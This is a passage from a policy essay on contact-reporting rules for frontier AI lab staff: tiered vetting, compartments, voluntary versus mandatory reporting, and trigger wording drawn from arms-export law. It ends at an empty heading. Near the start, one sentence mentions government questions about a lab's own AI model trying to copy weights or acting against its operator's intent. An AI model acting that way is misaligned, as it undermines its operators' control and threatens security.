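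Two questions concern notifying the government. One covers cases where a foreign-linked actor may have accessed, copied or removed weights or other sensitive information. The other covers cases where the company's own AI model tries something similar or otherwise acts against its operator's intent in a way that threatens national security. Neither covers a failed attempt to recruit an employee, which a cleared defense contractor would have to report. A lab could answer both questions fully and still have no way of learning that an employee had turned down an offer to buy its secrets.

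The last question was about what help from Congress or the government would be useful. A lab that wanted to introduce contact reporting could have answered by asking for somewhere to send the reports.

### Lyons's proposals and the House hearing

Lyons testified to Grassley's committee in the same month as the letter. He argued that prosecuting individuals cannot work, because China has made it rational for everyone involved to take part in economic espionage. Recruits may receive signing bonuses of half a million dollars or more, and China can legally punish citizens who refuse to cooperate with their government. He gave the example of American Superconductor, a Massachusetts company. In 2011, a Chinese customer recruited one of its employees to hand over its wind turbine software. The company went from more than 900 employees to fewer than 300. A US court fined the customer $59 million,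 but the customer kept making turbines with the stolen software.

He made ten proposals, most of them aimed at organizations. They include wider criminal liability for companies that profit from stolen secrets, import bans, patent reform, and tax credits and insurance for firms that invest in security. He would also let the government designate particular recruitment programs and front companies, and make it a crime to knowingly take money from them. An employer could then dismiss someone for being paid by a designated program without proving that they stole anything.

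Lyons makes two proposals that would reach further into a lab's workforce. The first would give technology companies federal authority to check employees for foreign ownership, control or influence, and have Congress override state laws that stand in the way, such as California's background-check law. The second would create a public register of organizations with support from a "country of concern", which would include having a key employee in a foreign talent program. To comply, a lab would have to ask its key employees about such programs, which would amount to a narrow reporting duty. But neither proposal would require an ordinary employee to report an approach.

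Lyons insisted that any new law should target "the party-state apparatus, not the Chinese people." He said Chinese nationals are often the first victims of the system, which puts pressure on their families and bans people from leaving the country, and that researchers often don't know who is behind the program that recruits them. His own proposal for checks on employees is hard to reconcile with this, because a check for foreign influence would most affect people with family in China, even if they have done nothing wrong. It would also do little to identify an employee who needs money but has no foreign ties.

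The House Intelligence Committee took up the threat to AI labs on July 21, at a hearing on security 25 years after the September 11 attacks. Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official under George W. Bush, told members that China's Ministry of State Security today would be "looking at frontier model companies", according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). H.R. McMaster, a former national security advisor, said that counterintelligence had fallen far behind the threat after years in which resources went to counterterrorism. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said that targets now include private companies especially.

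The witnesses wanted the government to do more, and none of the measures Defense One reported would require a lab's employees to do anything. Defense One also noted that recent executive orders on quantum computing give the FBI and the intelligence agencies specific tasks to protect that research from spies, while the White House has set up no equivalent counterintelligence framework for AI. A lab that required all employees to report now would have to design the rule on its own, and could not be sure that any agency would read their reports.

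## The case for binding only staff with access to weights or algorithmic secrets

Under a tiered duty, employees whose work would let them do more damage have to report more. An engineer who administers the servers that hold a lab's model weights could help a foreign government copy the lab's best model, while a payroll clerk could not, even under pressure. Supporters of tiers conclude that the lab has good reason to ask the engineer about her friends abroad but little reason to ask the clerk. Just Security argues more generally that the depth of vetting should depend on the harm a person's access could cause, which is how the US government already grades its own posts.

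Supporters argue that a reporting duty is worth having when the expected harm it prevents outweighs its burden on the employee and the lab. That expected harm is the harm the employee's access makes possible, multiplied by the chance that an outsider tries to use that employee and by the share of the risk that the duty would remove. Supporters tie the duty to access because the possible harm varies enormously between jobs.

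The other terms vary too. Reporting a stranger's offer of money takes a few minutes, while describing a relationship with a foreign partner is far more intrusive. A lab might therefore reasonably ask everyone about offers but only a few people about partners. If outsiders approach junior staff more often than senior staff, q is highest where H is low, which weakens the case for exempting junior staff.

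### The sensitivity levels in the SL5 Standard

The most detailed tiered scheme for AI labs comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of lab security staff, former officials and engineers. It is named after the highest of five security levels that Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues at the research organization RAND proposed in their 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the RAND team mapped 38 ways to attack a lab and estimated how feasible each one was.

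Each RAND level describes the attackers that a lab could probably stop. Level 1 covers amateurs, and level 2 adds professional hackers who look for easy opportunities. Level 3 adds criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 4 adds most routine operations by the leading state hacking and intelligence services. A lab at level 5 could plausibly withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

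RAND's levels rate a whole organization's defenses, while *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) rates individual jobs on a separate scale, SenL-1 to SenL-5. The lab would assign every position a sensitivity level based on its access to the most capable models and to security-critical infrastructure, and would review the levels every year.

Even employees at SenL-1, the level for ordinary corporate access, would fill in a "Private SF-86", a disclosure form modeled on the government's clearance questionnaire. Staff at SenL-1 and SenL-2 would sign a standard nondisclosure agreement and acknowledge that the lab monitors them. The lab would periodically check their criminal records and audit their accounts, and it would rescreen SenL-1 staff every 18 months.

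At SenL-3, employees would also have to report foreign contacts and accept restrictions on second jobs. At SenL-4, they would have to notify the lab of their travel and acknowledge that some operations need a second person's approval. The lab would also interview them and their references.

SenL-5 is for the custodians of the weights. They would follow special protocols, accept restrictions on what they do after leaving the lab, and be screened every 13 months. Monitoring intensifies with each level, and at SenL-5 the lab would closely watch everything the custodians do on its most restricted systems. Only they could enter the secure areas without an escort, though never alone.

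The rule that introduces contact reporting describes it only as "foreign contact reporting." It does not define a foreign contact, set a deadline, say who should receive reports or mention suspicious approaches, and it refers labs to a separate Sensitivity Levels Framework from November 2025 for the complete requirements. As worded, the rule would require an engineer at SenL-3 to report contact with a friend in Paris, but not with an American stranger who offered her money for source code.

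The scheme may also be less tiered than it looks. The government's SF-86 asks about foreign contacts. If the private version keeps those questions, every employee would disclose foreign contacts on joining and probably again at each screening. SenL-3 would then add only a duty to report new contacts between screenings.

The Task Force wants labs to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach level 5 within six months of deciding to do so. The standard therefore prepares labs for a decision they have not yet made. In the acknowledgments, the Task Force thanks security chiefs at Anthropic and OpenAI but notes that this does not imply endorsement. Labs have evidently thought about tiers like these, but that does not mean any lab has adopted them.

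### Doubts about private vetting

Thiergart and colleagues call their levels the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but they describe private vetting as "inherently limited". The first open question they list is whether labs will need the government's help through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, apparently a later draft of the screening rules, ranks a formal partnership with the government as the strongest option. Under that partnership, the government would investigate staff and decide who is fit for access. The sensitivity levels become the alternative for labs that have to do without one.

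These doubts are a reason not to rely on any private scheme, but they are also a reason for a lab to keep the covered group small. A lab can't verify most of what its employees report, and a government agency that agreed to help would be more willing to check 100 people than 3,000. The standard also requires two people to approve operations on the weights, partly because vetting may fail. This works even if one of them has hidden a contact.

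Gekker and colleagues also link closer scrutiny to access, proposing enhanced background checks for jobs with access to sensitive AI capabilities, particularly where foreign intelligence services may try to recruit staff. When they asked leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank security priorities, the leaders did not place this proposal among the ten most important.

Gekker and colleagues also estimate that a lab could reach RAND's level 3 in about a year and level 4 in two or three, but that level 5 would take at least five years and need active support from national security agencies. If they are right, the Task Force's target date is optimistic. They also warn that competition may discourage labs from adopting security measures that look like a disadvantage. A clearance-style questionnaire could easily be a disadvantage, because a researcher who dislikes it can take a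 job at a lab that doesn't use one. Tiers would reduce this disadvantage by requiring the questionnaire only for the jobs that need it, provided those jobs are few.

### Technology control plans

Companies in other industries already sort their staff by access to comply with export law. US rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. Defense contractors, chipmakers and universities therefore write technology control plans, which set out who may use controlled technology and under what conditions. The Commerce Department looks for six elements in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

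Just Security proposes that frontier labs adapt these plans. The main technical change is that labs would have to log what employees ask their internal models and what the models produce. In most industries, companies record who opened which file, but a lab employee can get a model to generate controlled information that no file contains.

The screening would have three levels. Most employees would need only a check of their status and of government lists. Those who query unreleased models, or who test whether models can help with weapons or cyberattacks, would also go through a review of their continuing ties to certain countries, modeled on US arms-export rules. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face something close to a security clearance. They would complete a detailed questionnaire, and the lab would weigh factors such as foreign influence and financial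 vulnerability and keep vetting them for as long as they held the job.

A lab could add contact reporting to the two upper grades fairly easily, since employees in those grades would already have answered questions about their ties. But control plans exist to manage access by foreign nationals, and some people who sell secrets, such as the former Army pilot Moinian, are Americans. A lab that based its reporting duty on a control plan would have to extend that duty to citizens with the same access.

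Another weakness of both Just Security's grades and the SL5 Standard is that they sort people mainly by their access to models. Thiergart and colleagues include AI research among the assets a lab must protect, yet they assign sensitivity levels by access to models and infrastructure. It is unclear what level they would assign to a researcher who knows how to train a model at half the usual cost but cannot copy one.

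### Counting the people with access

A lab can list the people who can move its weights, because weights are files. RAND's 2024 report recommends that labs keep weights only on servers, never on laptops, from the second of its five security levels upward. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues extended those levels to training methods and concluded that isolating methods this completely is extremely difficult and may be impossible. A method exists in code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and many engineers have to know it to use it. Experts at the workshop that informed their report said some of the most important ideas in the field were compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

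Suppose a lab has 3,000 employees (all figures here are illustrative). Forty run the storage systems and hold the encryption keys, another 45 have administrator rights on the machines that train and run the models, and 15 security staff can override the controls. Then 100 people, about 3 percent of the lab, can move the weights, and the access system lists all of them. If the lab also let 300 researchers load the weights directly to modify or study the models, the number would rise to 400. The lab can shorten this list by changing its systems.

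For the training methods, suppose that the staff divide as follows.

| Group | Employees | Share who know a valuable unpublished method | People who know one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and research engineers | 900 | 70% | 630 |
| Other engineers | 600 | 25% | 150 |
| Executives and senior managers | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Everyone else, including patent lawyers and assistants | 1,400 | 5% | 70 |
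| Whole lab | 3,000 | 30% | 900 |

A duty that covered everyone who knows a valuable method would bind 900 people, nine times as many as can move the weights. Covering both groups would bind between 900 and 1,000, depending on how much they overlap. The total also depends on how freely people share their work. If only 40 percent of researchers and 10 percent of other engineers knew a valuable method, it would be 540, still more than five times the number who can move the weights. If the shares were 90 and 50 percent, it would be 1,230.

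Under the middle assumptions, the duty would still exempt about two-thirds of the lab, but most of those people work in areas such as sales, support and administration. Seven in ten researchers would have to report. Researchers probably also have the most foreign ties, so a tiered duty that covers algorithmic secrets would give little relief to the people a general duty would affect most.

The lab would also struggle to work out who belongs on the list. It can check its logs to see who opened a document, but not who heard a colleague explain it in a code review or over lunch. A researcher who moves to another team loses access to the files but still remembers the method. Methods lose value over time, however. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that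 rate, a developer using two-year-old methods would need about eight times as much computing power as one using the latest. A lab could reasonably release people from the duty once the methods they know have become obsolete or public.

### Compartments

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mainly propose dividing research into compartments so that fewer people know each method. Their example is a fictional data researcher, Dr. Chen, who needs to know how a secret training recipe depends on the data. At a lab with no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read. At level 3, the recipe belongs to a compartment with a code name, a list of authorized members and its own nondisclosure agreement. Dr. Chen receives a summary that answers her question without revealing the recipe.

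A lab can use each compartment's membership list to determine whom a tiered duty binds. If the hypothetical lab put its five most valuable methods into compartments of 80 people each, the duty would bind at most 400 people for having access to those methods. But the lab would have to create the compartments before the methods spread, since it can't make people forget what they already know. Compartments also slow down research that combines ideas from several teams. The experts RAND consulted mostly agreed that strict protection would be costly, but disagreed about whether it was worth it.

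In this framework, staff report relationships only at level 4, which aims to stop state intelligence services. Those with access to the most sensitive methods would have to disclose every relationship that could create a conflict of interest or expose them to coercion. That is broader than a foreign-contact rule, because it would cover an American business partner. At level 3, which deals with insiders, a lab would screen new hires, make spot checks and monitor behavior, but would not ask for such disclosures. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what each level would probably require and do not recommend that every lab adopt it. Their framework still suggests that a lab worried mainly about disgruntled employees could do without contact reporting, while one worried about foreign states would eventually want it.

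### Who a tiered duty could miss

Critics object that sorting staff into tiers identifies targets. A foreign intelligence service would want a list of the people with the most sensitive access, and would want their answers to questions about debts and relatives even more. Hackers stole such files from the Office of Personnel Management in a breach that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues trace to a subcontractor's stolen credentials. Supporters can reply that professional profiles and published papers already show roughly who works on what. A duty on all staff would also create a larger store of private information, though it would not single out the people with the most access. A lab can keep its tiers confidential, but colleagues will notice who has to report a trip abroad.

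Executives could also fall outside the tiers, as the Nvidia case suggested, even though staff prepare slides for them that summarize the best methods. A lab could address this by basing tiers on what people hear as well as what they can open. The duty would then cover board members, chiefs of staff and some assistants. It might still miss an employee who obtains information that his job does not give him, for example with a recorder like the one prosecutors describe at OpenAI, because no list would show that access.

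The objection about junior staff is harder to answer. Outsiders may start with people who have little access because such people are easier to reach and can make introductions. In the earlier example, five people are approached, and each has a 50 percent chance of reporting it under a duty and a 10 percent chance without one. If only one of the five is in a covered tier, the lab has about a 20 percent chance of receiving at least two reports, compared with 81 percent under a general duty.

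Supporters of tiers can argue that an approach to someone without access does little direct harm. But the outsider may learn from that person who works on which project and who is short of money. Junior staff also get promoted. An engineer at SenL-2 might make a friend through a consulting offer and move to SenL-4 three years later. The SL5 Standard requires new screening when someone moves to a higher level, which would give the engineer an occasion to mention the friend, but only three years after the friendship began.

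A lab could avoid most of this problem by requiring everyone to report suspicious approaches and only the upper tiers to report foreign ties. SEAD 3 likewise requires all clearance holders to report elicitation but only some of them to report foreign property. The cost-benefit test also supports this arrangement, because reporting an approach is such a small burden that the duty can be worthwhile even for employees with little access. A lab that did this would accept much of the case for a general duty and use tiers mainly to limit its questions about employees' private lives.

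## The case for voluntary reporting and the case for collecting no contacts

Supporters of voluntary reporting think a lab will hear more from its staff if it asks for reports and punishes nobody for failing to make one. They argue that the people most worth hearing from are loyal employees who sense something odd about a new acquaintance. These employees already want to help, so the threat of punishment does little to encourage them, and it may silence those who have made a small mistake, such as chatting with a stranger for weeks before becoming suspicious.

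Suppose a lab requires reports within two working days. In June, an engineer realizes that a man she had lunch with in March was trying to get information about her work. If she reports him now, she admits that she is late and faces a penalty. If she says nothing, she faces the same penalty only if the lab finds out some other way. Unless the lab is certain to find out, her expected penalty is lower if she stays silent. For a private lunch, which the lab is unlikely to discover, it is much lower. Under a voluntary scheme, she faces no penalty either way. A lab that requires reports could promise to forgive late ones, but its scheme would then be close to voluntary.

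### The stranger at the gym

The best public example of such a report comes from Google. IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), relaying a New York Times investigation, describes an engineer in the company's AI division who met a woman at an Equinox gym in New York earlier that year. She said her hometown in California was close to his, and later suggested lunch near his hotel. He thought something "felt off" and reported her to Google's security team. He later heard that she was most likely a spy. A second person confirmed his account to the newspaper.

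Nothing in the account suggests that the woman asked about his work or that he knew of any foreign connection, so neither a rule on foreign ties nor one on suspicious approaches would clearly have required him to report her. He acted on a hunch, and a lab can't reasonably punish employees for failing to report hunches.

One anonymous case proves little, however. It is unclear whether Google's rules required him to report, and nobody has published evidence that the woman was a spy. Nobody can count the colleagues who met similar strangers and told no one. A member of Google's security team estimated that suspected honey traps, in which someone uses romance or sex to get secrets, had nearly doubled in a year. But a security team learns of most such incidents from staff, and labs have spent the year warning staff about strangers, so some of the increase may come from staff reporting more of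 the incidents that occur.

### Why people stay quiet

Research on other kinds of reporting suggests that many people don't report incidents for reasons a lab could address without punishing anyone. *Understanding Human and Interface Design Factors in Canadian Cybercrime Reporting* (2026) found that survey participants had reported only 127 of the 411 cyber incidents they experienced, or 31 percent. The most common reasons for not reporting were that the incident did not seem serious enough (24 percent), that the person did not know where to report it (22 percent) and that reporting seemed pointless (20 percent). Only 3 percent cited embarrassment, though embarrassed people may be reluctant to admit it in a survey.

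Fear matters more when people have to report something that could reflect badly on them. *Critical Incident Disclosing Behaviors and Associated Factors among Nurses*, a survey at Ethiopian hospitals, found that the odds of reporting an incident were 55 percent lower among nurses who feared administrative sanctions and 71 percent lower among those who complained of a lack of feedback. The survey can't show that fear or lack of feedback caused nurses to report less, but *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care*, a review of earlier research, also identified fear and a culture of blame as barriers to reporting.

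An employee who turns down a stranger has less to fear from reporting the contact than a nurse has from reporting that she gave the wrong drug. The comparison fits better if the employee answered a few of the stranger's questions first, or expects the security team to ask about her own background.

### What a voluntary scheme would need

A lab would first have to train its staff to recognize an approach. *Effects on incident reporting after educating residents in patient safety*, a controlled study of hospital doctors in training, found 19 reports in the eight months before a safety course began and 44 in the eight months after. The increase lasted for another eight months. But the number of doctors who said they had reported anything did not rise significantly. The course may have persuaded doctors who already reported incidents to report more often, which would help a lab less than hearing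 from new people.

Staff also need one easy way to report anything that worries them. *When technology is not enough* (2025) found that most of the employees interviewed at an industrial company knew about the button for reporting suspicious emails but were unsure what else to report or how. A lab with separate channels for emails, travel and personal approaches would probably have the same problem.

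*Phishing in Organizations* (2021) describes a much larger experiment with an easy reporting channel. For 15 months, more than 21,000 employees of one company had a button for reporting phishing emails, which trick people into revealing passwords or opening harmful files. Employees who frequently used computers reported 22 percent of the simulated phishing emails they received. If lab staff reported personal approaches at that rate, and an outsider approached five of them, the lab would have about a 30 percent chance of receiving two or more reports. In the earlier example, the chance was 8 percent without a duty to report and 81 percent with one.

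The extra work was small. About 68 percent of reports were accurate, and software sorted most of them, leaving human staff roughly 1.5 emails a day. A lab could automate less of the work, because someone has to read an account of a strange conversation and probably talk to the employee. The researchers also doubted whether their results would apply to software companies with very specialized staff.

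Feedback appeared to help too. Employees whom the company thanked for correct reports later reported more than employees who heard only about their mistakes. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because the group without thanks also included people who had reported only harmless emails. For a lab, feedback might mean telling an employee within a few days whether the security team recognized the stranger's name. The Google engineer got this kind of answer, which gives him a good reason to report the next odd encounter.

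The lab should also promise not to punish anyone who reports in good faith, even if the report is late or mistaken. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* describes a model in Danish aviation law, under which pilots and air traffic controllers are immune from prosecution and discipline if they report an incident within 72 hours. The immunity does not cover accidents, deliberate sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. A lab would need a longer deadline or none, because an employee may take months to realize what a new friend wants. It would also need an exception for someone who has knowingly sold secrets, although it could treat a confession leniently.

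Promising not to discipline employees who report contacts would not be enough if they expected to lose their projects. Danish employers may retrain an air traffic controller or restrict his duties after a report, but never as a punishment. A lab could likewise suspend an employee's access while it looked into a contact, as long as it protected her pay and told her when it would review the decision.

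Finally, the lab would have to limit who sees the reports. At Naviair, the Danish air traffic control company, reports go into a locked compartment that only safety investigators can open. The investigators may give management a reporter's name only in cases of reduced competence, gross negligence or substance abuse, and the law punishes breaches of confidentiality. A lab could restrict names to two or three investigators who have no say in promotions.

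Gekker and colleagues want lab employees to "report concerning contacts proactively", which is closer to voluntary reporting than to a rule with penalties. But they also favor clearance-style vetting for sensitive jobs, so they do not support relying on voluntary reporting alone.

### Comparisons from aviation and medicine

No published study compares voluntary and mandatory reporting of contacts at technology companies. The closest comparisons come from safety reporting, and they suggest that requiring people to report achieves little unless they trust the system and find it easy to use.

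Denmark replaced voluntary reporting of flight safety problems with a mandatory system in August 2001. Flight reports increased by more than 75 percent under the new system, according to the Danish aviation authority's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). The authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002, and reporting stayed near that level, averaging about 3,700 a year over more than five years, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007).

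Supporters of a duty can cite this result, but Denmark introduced the duty, confidentiality and immunity at the same time, so nobody can tell how much the duty contributed. An earlier episode suggests that confidentiality mattered a great deal. Christensen recounts that in 1997 freedom-of-information law forced the authority to reveal what people had reported. By 1998, reports had fallen to half their 1996 level. If the authority measured its 75 percent increase from that low point, the new system may have done little more than recover the lost reports.

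Pilots and controllers also have a reason to report that lab employees usually lack. When two aircraft come too close, the pilots and the controller may all know about it, and the Danish law protects each of them only if he files his own report. A controller who expects a pilot to report therefore has a strong reason to report too. A researcher who has dinner with a recruiter can usually expect that nobody else will tell the lab.

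A duty to report can do little without such support, as a Canadian law shows. Since December 2019, hospitals have had to report serious harm from medication to the national health department. Lavallée, Corbin and colleagues (2024), in *Underreporting of adverse events to health authorities by healthcare professionals*, examined 500 randomly selected patient records from one Quebec hospital, 125 for each year from 2018 to 2021. They identified 302 serious events and found no evidence that staff had reported any of them, before or after the law took effect.

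The hospital's internal register did contain 76 reports from the two years after the law took effect, when it had about 32,000 hospitalizations. At the rate found in the sample, those hospitalizations would have involved roughly 20,000 serious events, so staff reported about 0.4 percent of them. The study was too small to detect a rise from zero to that level, but it shows that the law did not produce widespread reporting. It covered a single hospital during a pandemic, when the law was still little known. A lab could explain a rule to its employees far more easily, and they would encounter suspicious strangers much less often than hospital staff encounter harm from medication.

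Voluntary reporting also has a poor record. *Event Reporting*, from the patient safety organization ECRI, cites a US government study in which hospital staff, without clear reporting requirements, failed to report 86 percent of harmful events. It adds that staff also report too little under mandatory systems. The National Academies' report on medical errors, *To Err Is Human* (2000), concluded that medicine needed both mandatory and voluntary reporting, with voluntary reporting mainly for errors that caused little or no harm.

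The number of reports is also a poor measure of success. Cleared defense contractors and universities must report suspicious contacts. According to figures IANS cites, their reports fell from about 32,000 to just over 22,000 between the last two annual counts, while the number of incidents in which the government identified foreign entities seeking sensitive information or technology rose from about 2,700 to 2,900. A lab could therefore receive fewer reports under a voluntary scheme and still learn nearly as much, if most of the unreported contacts were harmless.

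### The argument for keeping no records

A more radical view is that labs should not collect reports of staff contacts at all. No prominent organization appears to have made the full case for this view, but it draws on familiar worries about personnel files.

A lab that records who its employees know creates a file that others can use for purposes the employees never agreed to. A manager in a dispute with a researcher might want to see it. A court could order the lab to hand it over, even if the lab had promised to keep it confidential. Congress might ask for it, since senators have already asked labs how many Chinese nationals they employ. Hackers might steal it, as they stole the government's clearance files.

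Aviation again offers evidence that exposure discourages reporting. After prosecutors in the Netherlands charged three air traffic controllers over a 1998 runway incident, controllers filed half as many reports, according to the aviation journalist Moxon. The court found the three partly at fault but did not punish them. The safety researchers Dekker and Laursen write that the threat of exposure in court also sharply reduced or ended reporting in other confidential systems. One subpoena could reduce or end reporting at a lab, and staff at other labs would hear about it.

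Immigrants would bear most of the burden of a file on employees' contacts, because they would usually have the most ties to record and the most to lose if it leaked. Some of the relatives listed might live under governments that punish them for having family at an American lab. The file could also make foreign scientists reluctant to join, and European data protection law would restrict what a lab could keep on staff in Europe.

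Opponents of collecting employees' contacts argue that a lab can protect its weights without this information. If copying the weights requires two people's approval and is logged, the lab does not need to know whether either person has relatives in China. These controls also work against an American with no foreign ties who needs money. Constantin reports that labs already use access controls and monitoring, so they could spend the money for a contact-reporting program on improving those.

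### Replies to both positions

The argument against keeping records of contacts is convincing for protecting model weights but much weaker for protecting training methods, because technical controls do not stop a researcher from talking. A lab that refused to hear about approaches would also be unable to warn employees about a fake recruiter. It would still hear about some approaches, because worried employees would email the security team.

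The danger of misuse also depends on what the file contains. A report about a fake consultancy mostly concerns the firm, so the lab can keep the firm's name and the questions it asked, and delete the employee's name after following up. A report about an employee's fiancé, however, is useless without both names. The objections to contact files therefore apply mainly to records of foreign ties.

Voluntary schemes, by contrast, tend to miss people who are embarrassed or already compromised. *Modeling Behavioral Signals in Job Scams* (2026) found that only 3 of 37 people who had encountered job scams reported them to any authority or platform. The sample is tiny, but the finding is relevant because foreign intelligence services commonly use fake job offers to approach people. In the phishing experiment, only 6 percent of employees who fell for a simulated email and had not been told about the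 trick reported it immediately.

A duty to report would not reach all of these people. Many of the employees who fell for the email probably never realized they had been fooled, so a rule could not make them report it. A duty may make reporting easier for an employee who is ashamed of having believed a flattering stranger, since she can say the rules require it. Someone who has already taken money for secrets will probably keep quiet whether reporting is required or voluntary.

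### A rule for approaches but not for ties

A hybrid rule would require all employees to report suspicious approaches, such as an offer of money for unpublished methods or a threat against a relative, but would not ask them about foreign friends, partners or family. The lab would encourage but not require reports of encounters that merely feel odd, like the one at the gym. This resembles the division in *To Err Is Human* between mandatory reporting for serious cases and voluntary reporting for the rest.

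The lab could give both kinds of report the protections of the Danish system. It could also punish only employees who knowingly conceal a clear attempt to obtain secrets, so that someone who was slow to understand what was happening could still report it safely. This would answer most of the argument about fear.

A lab that adopted the hybrid rule would learn about a risky relationship only after the other person asked for something improper, and only if the employee recognized that the request was improper. The Nvidia and OpenAI cases illustrate this drawback.

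Approaches and ties also overlap. If an old classmate in Beijing asks a researcher how her lab trains its models, she has to report someone she has known for 20 years, and the lab learns about the friendship as well as the question. But it learns about only that friend, because he asked about its training, and has no reason to ask her about her other friends.

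## Which contacts a researcher would have to report

Every contact-reporting rule has to specify what triggers an employee's duty to report. A lab can choose among five triggers: the other person's nationality; a continuing or close relationship; affiliation with a foreign government, military or listed body; an offer of money, gifts or work; and suspicious conduct.

The triggers produce very different numbers of reports. Suppose a researcher speaks with 60 people at a conference. Thirty-five are foreign nationals, including four continuing co-authors and one close friend. One of the others, an American she had not met before, asks how her lab trains its models and offers her paid consulting work.

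### Five triggers and their wording

A nationality rule could read:

> Researchers must report anyone outside the company they have a conversation with and know to be a foreign citizen. Routine dealings with shops, hotels and the like are exempt. Researchers must not ask about anyone's citizenship in order to comply.

The researcher would file 35 reports, none of them about the stranger. If 200 of the lab's researchers had similar conversations, the security team would receive 7,000 reports. At ten minutes each, one person would need about 29 weeks to read them.

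The last sentence of the rule borrows from the Department of Energy (2001), which oversees the US nuclear weapons laboratories. It told staff not to try to find out someone's nationality if asking would be unnatural. Even if a rule based on nationality is legal, employees afraid of breaking the rule may guess nationality from names and accents, and report Americans.

A lab could limit the rule to a list of countries, but such lists go out of date. Firestein (2007), in *Time to Overhaul Contact Reporting Requirements*, wrote that the State Department had announced a narrower reporting rule for its diplomats, which never took effect, though many diplomats thought it had. The old rule still covered any relationship with a citizen of a communist country.

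A relationship rule could read:

A researcher would have to report a relationship with any foreign citizen other than a parent, child or sibling if it has lasted, or is likely to last, for months and involves affection, personal obligation or a regular exchange of private or research information. The researcher would report each relationship once, and again only if it changes significantly.

She would file five reports, on the four co-authors and the friend, and no new ones if she meets the same people next year. If the lab left out research information, she would probably report only the friend.

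Employees may still disagree about what counts as a relationship. The Department of Energy dropped the phrase "close and continuing" because it caused confusion, according to its *Reportable Contacts FAQ*, an older guide for staff. The guide used examples instead. An employee who confided in a friend from a sensitive country about his failing marriage had to report the friend, but an employee who chatted with foreign parents at children's soccer games didn't have to report them.

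An affiliation rule could read:

A researcher would have to report any conversation with someone they know, or have good reason to believe, works for or represents a foreign government, military or intelligence service, or an organization on the company's list. A public university or hospital would count only if it is on the list.

Suppose two of the foreign nationals work at government research institutes, one at a listed university and 12 at other public universities. The researcher would file three reports under this rule, or 15 without its last sentence. The rule targets foreign states more directly than a nationality rule does, and it would catch a diplomat who hands over a business card. But it depends on people being honest about their employers, so it would miss an intelligence officer who claims to work for a consultancy.

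Some lab staff meet foreign officials as part of their job. The Victorian Government's *Protocol for reporting suspicious contacts*, which applies to state employees in Australia, exempts official meetings if someone keeps a formal record of the topics discussed. A lab could do the same for its policy team.

A rule on money, gifts and jobs could read:

> Report any offer of paid consulting, paid travel or a gift worth more than $100 from anyone outside the company, and any job offer from an organization based abroad, whether or not you accept it.

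The researcher would have to report only the stranger. If a university offered to pay her fare to give a lecture, she would have to report that too. The requirement to report job offers would be harder to enforce, because an employee who reports an offer also tells her employer that she might leave.

A conduct rule could read:

A researcher would have to report anyone, of any nationality, who seeks unpublished technical information or details of a colleague's access without a legitimate need, threatens the researcher or their family, or keeps pressing after the researcher declines to answer. A researcher who was unsure whether to report a contact would ask the security team.

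This also produces one report, about the stranger. The word "unpublished" is important. The Victorian protocol lists a strong interest in one aspect of an employee's work as a warning sign, but people show that kind of interest in most good conversations at a research conference.

### The substantive-contacts test in arms-export law

Section 126.18 of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the main US rules on arms exports, contains a test that combines several of these triggers. The section applies to foreign companies that receive American defense technology and employ citizens of other countries, so a US lab would be borrowing the test, as Just Security proposes in its plan for graded screening.

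Such a company can give these employees access if they hold a security clearance from the host government. Otherwise it must screen them for "substantive contacts" with restricted countries and have them sign a nondisclosure agreement. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees* defines these contacts to include:

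- regular travel to a restricted country
- recent or continuing contact with its agents, brokers or nationals
- business relationships with people from the country
- a residence there
- a salary or other continuing payment from there
- continued demonstrated allegiance to the country
- any other act that indicates a risk of diversion, meaning that the technology could reach someone not authorized to have it

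The section provides that nationality alone does not bar an employee from access. The State Department (2022) proposed deleting that phrase, but it was still in the regulations in June 2026.

Nationality still matters under this test, but mainly the nationality of the people the employee knows. If an employee has substantive contacts with people from the most heavily restricted countries, including China, the rule presumes a risk of diversion unless the State Department decides otherwise.

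At a lab, the test would cover an American-born engineer who visits his in-laws in Chengdu every year, a researcher who writes papers with a professor in Beijing, and a Chinese researcher who regularly phones her parents. It would not cover a colleague who left China as a child and has no ties there, or an employee whose only foreign contact is a French partner. Saudi Arabia is not on the restricted list, so the test would probably have missed the Saudi ties that prosecutors describe in the OpenAI case, unless the lab treated them as another sign of diversion risk.

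The State Department's guidance is less strict than the presumption suggests. According to *Implementation Considerations* (2011), contact alone does not necessarily disqualify anyone, and the company should look at what the contact involves, such as whether a business contact's firm is a front or whether a relative's work creates a risk. The department's *Frequently Asked Questions* call the test a "discretionary standard" and tell companies to try to resolve doubtful cases themselves before asking the government. A lab would therefore need someone able to make these judgments, and two labs could judge the same friendship differently.

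The test also covers only the ties an employee has at the time of screening. The sample nondisclosure agreement in the guidance adds a continuing duty to promptly report any request to give controlled or proprietary data to someone without authority to have it. The request triggers this duty, whatever the person's nationality. If two of the researcher's four co-authors were Chinese citizens and the other two and her friend were European, she would disclose the Chinese co-authors at screening and report the stranger under the agreement.

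### The Sandia list

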